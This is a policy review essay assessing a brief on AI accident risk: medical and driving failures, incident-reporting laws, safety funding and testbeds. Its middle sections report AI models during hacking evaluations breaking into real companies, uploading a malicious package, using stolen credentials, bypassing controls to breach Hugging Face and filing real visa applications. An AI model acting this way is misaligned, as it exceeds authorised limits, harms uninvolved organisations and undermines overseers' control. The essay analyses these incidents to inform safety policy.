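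Researchers disagree about how much skin tone itself matters. The same review reports that Benčević and colleagues (2024) found that software that outlines lesions did much worse on darker skin. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) reports only weak correlations between overall skin tone and outline quality. The difference in colour between the lesion and the surrounding skin mattered more. The two results may be compatible, since a dark lesion stands out less on dark skin. If so, adding pictures of low-contrast lesions on skin of any colour might help more than adding pictures of dark skin.

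All these studies tested software on images, so they cannot show whether anyone received a late diagnosis. The evidence is also patchy. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found 18 suitable studies, but only six reported complete counts of right and wrong diagnoses. Arnold and Toner were right that such software can work less well on darker skin, but the hundreds of deaths they described remain hypothetical.

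### Cars, and the case against blaming perception

Driverless vehicles still fail in unusual conditions. According to press reports in Atherton's roundup, a Waymo taxi drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026, and the water swept it into a waterway. Other Waymo taxis entered closed motorway construction zones in Arizona and California. In Chicago, a delivery robot failed to detect the glass of a bus shelter and crashed into it. The systems may have handled floods, closed lanes and clear glass badly because they had seldom encountered them, but the reports don't establish that cause. Nor do they establish how many miles such vehicles drive without incident. They are even weaker evidence about needless braking, the fault in Arnold and Toner's taxi scenario, because a car that stops for no reason seldom makes the news unless another car hits it.

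In cars with driver assistance, the driver is supposed to catch the software's errors. Hoffmann describes an investigation by the US road safety regulator into crashes of such cars. In many of the crashes, the software had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour covers about 27 metres in a second, so even an attentive driver could have done little. The regulator also found that drivers had stopped paying attention, partly because of how manufacturers had designed the cars.

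Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, make a broader argument from two deaths that Arnold and Toner also cite. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry in Florida after failing to distinguish the lorry's white side from the sky. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian whom its software had not identified as one. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated both crashes, put more weight on other causes than on these apparent robustness failures. The Tesla driver had relied too heavily on the automation, and the car had no effective way of checking that he was paying attention. The Uber operator was looking at a phone, and the board blamed an inadequate safety culture at the company, where managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did.

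Raji and Dobbe point out that these cars were in effect still being tested on public roads, so everyone involved should have expected perception errors. They think an inquiry needs to explain why the safeguards did not work. That is a good reason to look beyond the misread image, but the image still matters, because nobody would have died if the cars had recognised the obstacles in time, however careless the company or driver. Investigators also tend to stress causes that someone could have fixed at the time, and in 2018 it was easier to make managers review recordings than to build a vision system that never missed a pedestrian.

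Arnold and Toner's framework partly accommodates the objection. A driver's overreliance fits their assurance category, and two of their risk factors, competitive pressure and inattentive users, describe how organisations and people fail to stop a fault. But all three types of failure describe the system, so none clearly covers managers who, like Uber's, have the means to monitor a system and don't use them. The categories alone would lead a reader to look for Uber's mistake in the software.

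### Break-ins during tests at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a very different set of accidents, in which the AI company's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the models were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests. The company found the incidents in July 2026 by searching 141,006 past test runs, and later found a fourth, from January.

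The models responded differently to the same mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, recognised that the company was real, and continued as if the company were part of the exercise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's infrastructure.

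These were at least partly robustness failures by Arnold and Toner's definition. A false statement about the internet connection is an abnormal input, and Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its bounds. Mythos 5 also treated the date on the machines, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment, presumably because its training data came from earlier years. That looks like a clear case of distributional shift.

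Anthropic at first took a similar view. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, in which a model does not behave as its makers intend. In September it withdrew that judgement and described the conduct as misaligned. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the original incident, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were also much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the consequences.

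These experiments are strong evidence that the unexpected conditions don't fully explain the models' behaviour. If the false instruction had only misled Mythos 5, correcting the impression should have changed what it did, as it did for Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The misconfiguration gave the models an opportunity to do harm, but it doesn't explain why some of them continued once they had reason to stop.

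The same failure can reflect both misalignment and poor robustness, however. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. If so, a habit that was harmless in training became dangerous outside it, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right after the coin had moved. The analogy is imperfect, because Mythos 5 sometimes behaved recklessly in training too, for instance by paying with a colleague's card on the grounds that it was in a test environment.

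The five risk factors fit these incidents only moderately well. Complexity certainly contributed, since a package meant for a fictional company spread to systems the model had not known about. Speed did not, because each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, ample time to intervene if anyone had been watching. The operators were not untrained either. Something like competitive pressure may have affected Mythos 5 in particular. Anthropic had trained one version on tasks that rewarded the model for giving up when it met a legitimate barrier, and another without them. It released the second because staff found it more usable, and now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake.

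A later experiment supports that view and suggests that broader training can make models less brittle. The researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy's average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 per cent. Both results come from simulations, where a model that assumes nothing is real is right, so they are weaker evidence about what the newer models would do on the real internet.

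## What did the report ask governments to do, and what have they done?

Arnold and Toner recommended that the US federal government share information about accidents, fund safety research, build standards and testing capacity, and work with other countries. They thought consumer pressure might help, but not enough. Governments have since done the most about information sharing, mainly through rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), but none of the six robustness scenarios involves a frontier model.

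### Sharing information about accidents

Arnold and Toner suggested a federal repository of AI accidents and near misses, because engineers can't prevent failures they have never heard of, and each company sees mainly its own. Their two models were the National Transportation Safety Board's database of aviation accidents and the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where companies and government exchange intelligence about cyber threats. To get companies to contribute, the government could keep commercially sensitive details confidential, set common reporting standards, or make some reports compulsory.

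The Board investigates accidents itself and publishes its findings, so anyone can learn from them. A sharing centre can pass on warnings faster, but it depends on what its members are willing to tell one another.

Five years later, the United States had no general system of either kind for AI. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leak. But Merken and Scarcella point out in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, consumer harm or effect on investors.

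### Reporting laws in Europe, California and New York

Three laws do require incident reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares what triggers a report under each. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices and safety components of the electricity supply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which California defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

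| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | As in California |
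| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Near misses | Not covered | Only through the deception trigger | As in California |
| Start date | August 2026 in the original Act | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The European date could slip. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems to as late as August 2028, and Article 73 will cover few systems until the Act's list of high-risk systems takes effect.

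New York's legislature first tied its definition to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but then adopted California's definition. This supports the view in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) that California's choices about its law have consequences well beyond the state.

Short deadlines have a limited effect because they start only when a company knows about the incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives the example of an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour rule could have brought that notice forward by a few days at most, and better monitoring by about two months. Automated monitoring also has limits. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services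 in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

### What the rules missed at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents bypassed internal controls during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), the voluntary investigations that followed identified concrete lessons but were too limited in scope to answer some important questions. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

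The wording of the law helps explain why. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. The deception trigger comes closest to applying, but a company could dispute each of its conditions: the model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke them, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, probably because the AI Act separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report incidents. But GovAI notes that the European rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. It recommends both, along with mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

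The public learned about this breach and similar ones from researchers, government testers and the companies involved. Nobody can count the incidents that companies kept to themselves, so these cases don't show that voluntary disclosure works well enough.

### Bills in Congress

In 2024, Congresswoman Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced a bill to improve the tracking of AI incidents, according to her office. Representative Nathaniel Moran proposed a more demanding bill in June 2026. His *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers of designated models to tell the Secretary of Commerce within seven days about certain behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems.

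The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify. The bill exempts behaviour that appears only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, provided the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production. The agents attacked a real company, so their behaviour is hard to dismiss as peculiar to a test, although OpenAI could have argued that a hacking test is meant to elicit hacking.

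Moran's bill also covers serious near misses, but only if luck or an outsider, rather than the developer's own safeguards, prevented the harm. This limit would keep down the number of reports, but it would also exclude many cases that show which safeguards work. Hoefer considers that knowledge one of the main benefits of collecting reports.

Under the bill, nobody could obtain a report through freedom-of-information law or use it as evidence against the developer, and governments could not use it to regulate the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. The developer would remain liable for anything that others established independently. Failing to report could cost up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offence.

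Arnold and Toner had suggested making reports confidential and mandatory, and the bill sensibly does both. Without some protection, companies have good reason to write guarded reports, because a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew is what a plaintiff would most like to have. But the bill provides for sharing reports only with other agencies and, in less detail, with congressional leaders. It does not provide for informing other developers, who are most likely to repeat the mistake.

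The bill had a single Republican sponsor and went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). A broader bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that this bill set a 72-hour deadline and that three of its four triggers required no harm. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

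### The White House and NIST in October 2026

The executive branch moved faster. In early October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. An Anthropic test prompted the force's first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The company had asked a model to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and eventually filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

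The Force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. However, Congress had passed no law that would penalise a developer simply for failing to disclose an incident. At its first formal meeting, the Force adopted a charter and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The Force may also have urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to the software company Emergent, which would give developers an incentive to report.

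A day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The breach of Hugging Face and the visa applications both fit the first definition, so the guidance fills the gap in California's law for any company that chooses to follow it.

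The guidance is less useful for robustness failures because the agencies wrote it for agents that exceed their limits. Arnold and Toner worried mostly about systems that stay within their limits but misinterpret the world. Global Eye, the fictional missile defence system, has its operators' permission to fire when it detects a launch, so its misreading of the glare would not be a control incident. The definition of a control incident also excludes actions directed by an adversary, such as those that follow from malicious instructions hidden in a document.

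NIST attributes its work on incidents to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) notes that the plan called for the government to add AI to its existing incident response doctrine. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

### Who would have to report the six scenarios?

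The California and New York laws would not require developers to report any of the six scenarios, because none involves a frontier model. Moran's bill would probably not cover them either. It lists behaviour such as evading oversight and capabilities such as designing weapons. It could extend to a misdiagnosis or a blackout only through a catch-all clause, which the Secretary of Commerce would have to activate through a new rule. Other rules would cover some of the scenarios, as the table below shows. The Article 73 column assumes that the article applies in full and that the accident happened in Europe, while the last column assumes that it happened in the United States.

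| Scenario | EU Article 73 | Existing American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-cancer app | Only as a breach of fundamental rights; other harm falls under medical-device law | Yes, to the Food and Drug Administration |
| Face on a bus | No, vehicle law applies | Yes, to the road safety regulator |
| Phantom missiles | No, the Act exempts military systems | Military channels only |
| Data-feed blackout | Perhaps | Yes, as a power cut |
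| Chemical plant | Perhaps, if the controller counts as high-risk | Yes, as a chemical release |
| Deceived targeting system | No, the Act exempts military systems | Military channels only |

It is unclear whether the blackout would have to be reported, because Article 73 requires a disruption of infrastructure to be serious and irreversible, and engineers can usually restore power within hours or days. OptiVolt also might not count as high-risk, because Enercorp uses it to earn money from electricity, not as a safety component. If OptiVolt is covered and someone dies because of the blackout, the company has ten days to report.

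American rules for medical devices go further than any of the AI laws. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report evidence that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to hurt someone, so the rules in effect cover near misses. But the duty begins only when the manufacturer has reason to suspect the device. A melanoma that the app missed would look to a doctor like any other late diagnosis, and in the scenario researchers took several years to notice the pattern.

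Crash reporting rules would make the taxi accidents harder for vehicle makers to overlook. In June 2021, shortly before the brief was published, the road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. A 2025 revision gave them five days to report serious crashes and let them report many less serious ones monthly. Thousands of collisions beside buses, all involving one company's taxis, would stand out quickly in these reports.

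Federal rules also require prompt notice of large power cuts and of chlorine releases of 10 pounds or more. But these reports would go to different agencies and would mainly describe the outage or the gas release. An official who read only one of them would be unlikely to notice that OptiVolt and the chemical plant's controller had failed in the same way, by acting on bad data. A shared repository could reveal that, which is the best argument for Arnold and Toner's proposal. The repository would include military accidents only if the armed forces chose to contribute them.

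### Funding safety research

Arnold and Toner wrote that government and industry spent billions of dollars a year on AI research and almost nothing on safety. Their only evidence for the claim about safety spending was one 2019 article. They compared funding safety research to earlier federal investments that had led to secure communication protocols and the sensors in airbags. Congress had just called on the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy to fund "trustworthy AI", but Arnold and Toner questioned how much money would follow.

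In a CSET study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) identified three clusters of papers on robustness. Adversarial examples dominated the clusters, though only one of the six robustness scenarios involves an attack. The clusters can't show whether researchers neglected distributional shift, because Toner and Acharya left that term out of their search.

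In 2023 the National Science Foundation and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy launched a $20 million programme on safe learning-enabled systems. Civilian agencies were then spending well over $1 billion a year on AI research, so the whole programme equalled less than 2 per cent of one year's spending. Total spending on safety was higher, because agencies also pay for relevant work under other names and AI companies fund their own. Still, the comparison suggests that explicit federal funding for safety remained small two years after the brief.

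### Standards and the proposed testbed

In 2021 there was no accepted definition of safe AI and no standard way to test a system for accident risk. Arnold and Toner asked Congress to fund a National AI Testbed and NIST to create it. Public bodies and companies would use this digital platform of standardised datasets, code and test environments to stress-test their systems. Arnold and Toner saw it as complementing the framework for managing AI risks that Congress had already told NIST to write.

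NIST published that framework in 2023. A presentation by NIST (2026) also lists a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and a centre that arranges testing of commercial AI systems. In 2024 the agency released Dioptra, free software for measuring how well models withstand attacks. Dioptra provides part of what Arnold and Toner wanted, but a hospital or utility would still have to find suitable data and decide what to test.

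A testbed would help with some scenarios more than others. For the skin-cancer app, a standard collection of images across all skin tones would probably have exposed the fault before release, if the developer had reported results for each group separately. For Global Eye, the testbed would need examples of that glare, which its designers might not think to include. Developers would also learn what the tests contained and could tune their systems to pass them. NIST would have to keep adding new conditions, preferably from accident reports, so the first recommendation would make the third more useful.

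Federal testing has meanwhile concentrated on frontier models. NIST's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, helped write the October guidance. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Developers and the public need to trust a tester's results even when those results embarrass the government or a favoured company.

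The Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and members of Congress want to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. All three bills concern advanced models, so they would do little for the maker of a simple diagnostic app.

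### Working across borders

Arnold and Toner thought American safety work would achieve more if it drew on allies' skills and market power. They suggested working through research alliances, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the OECD.

ISO has since published a method for checking the robustness of neural networks mathematically. The OECD agreed on a definition of an AI incident in 2024 and published a common reporting framework in 2025, which it intends as a benchmark for all countries and sectors. Sidhu and colleagues point out that both are based on harm that has already occurred. The AI Incident Database also accepts reports of near harm, and Dixon and Frase's 2025 proposal for compulsory reporting counts near misses as incidents. Countries that adopt the OECD's definition unchanged would therefore find it easier to compare their accidents, but would collect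 fewer of the early warnings that Arnold and Toner wanted.

The United States, Britain, Japan and several other governments, but not China, formed a network of national AI safety institutes in 2024. Its members have jointly tested AI models.

Arnold and Toner hoped that accidents might be a subject for talks with China, which faces the same risks. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a step forward, but it would not have prevented the disaster in the Global Eye scenario, where software launches only defensive interceptors and Chinese commanders order the retaliation themselves.
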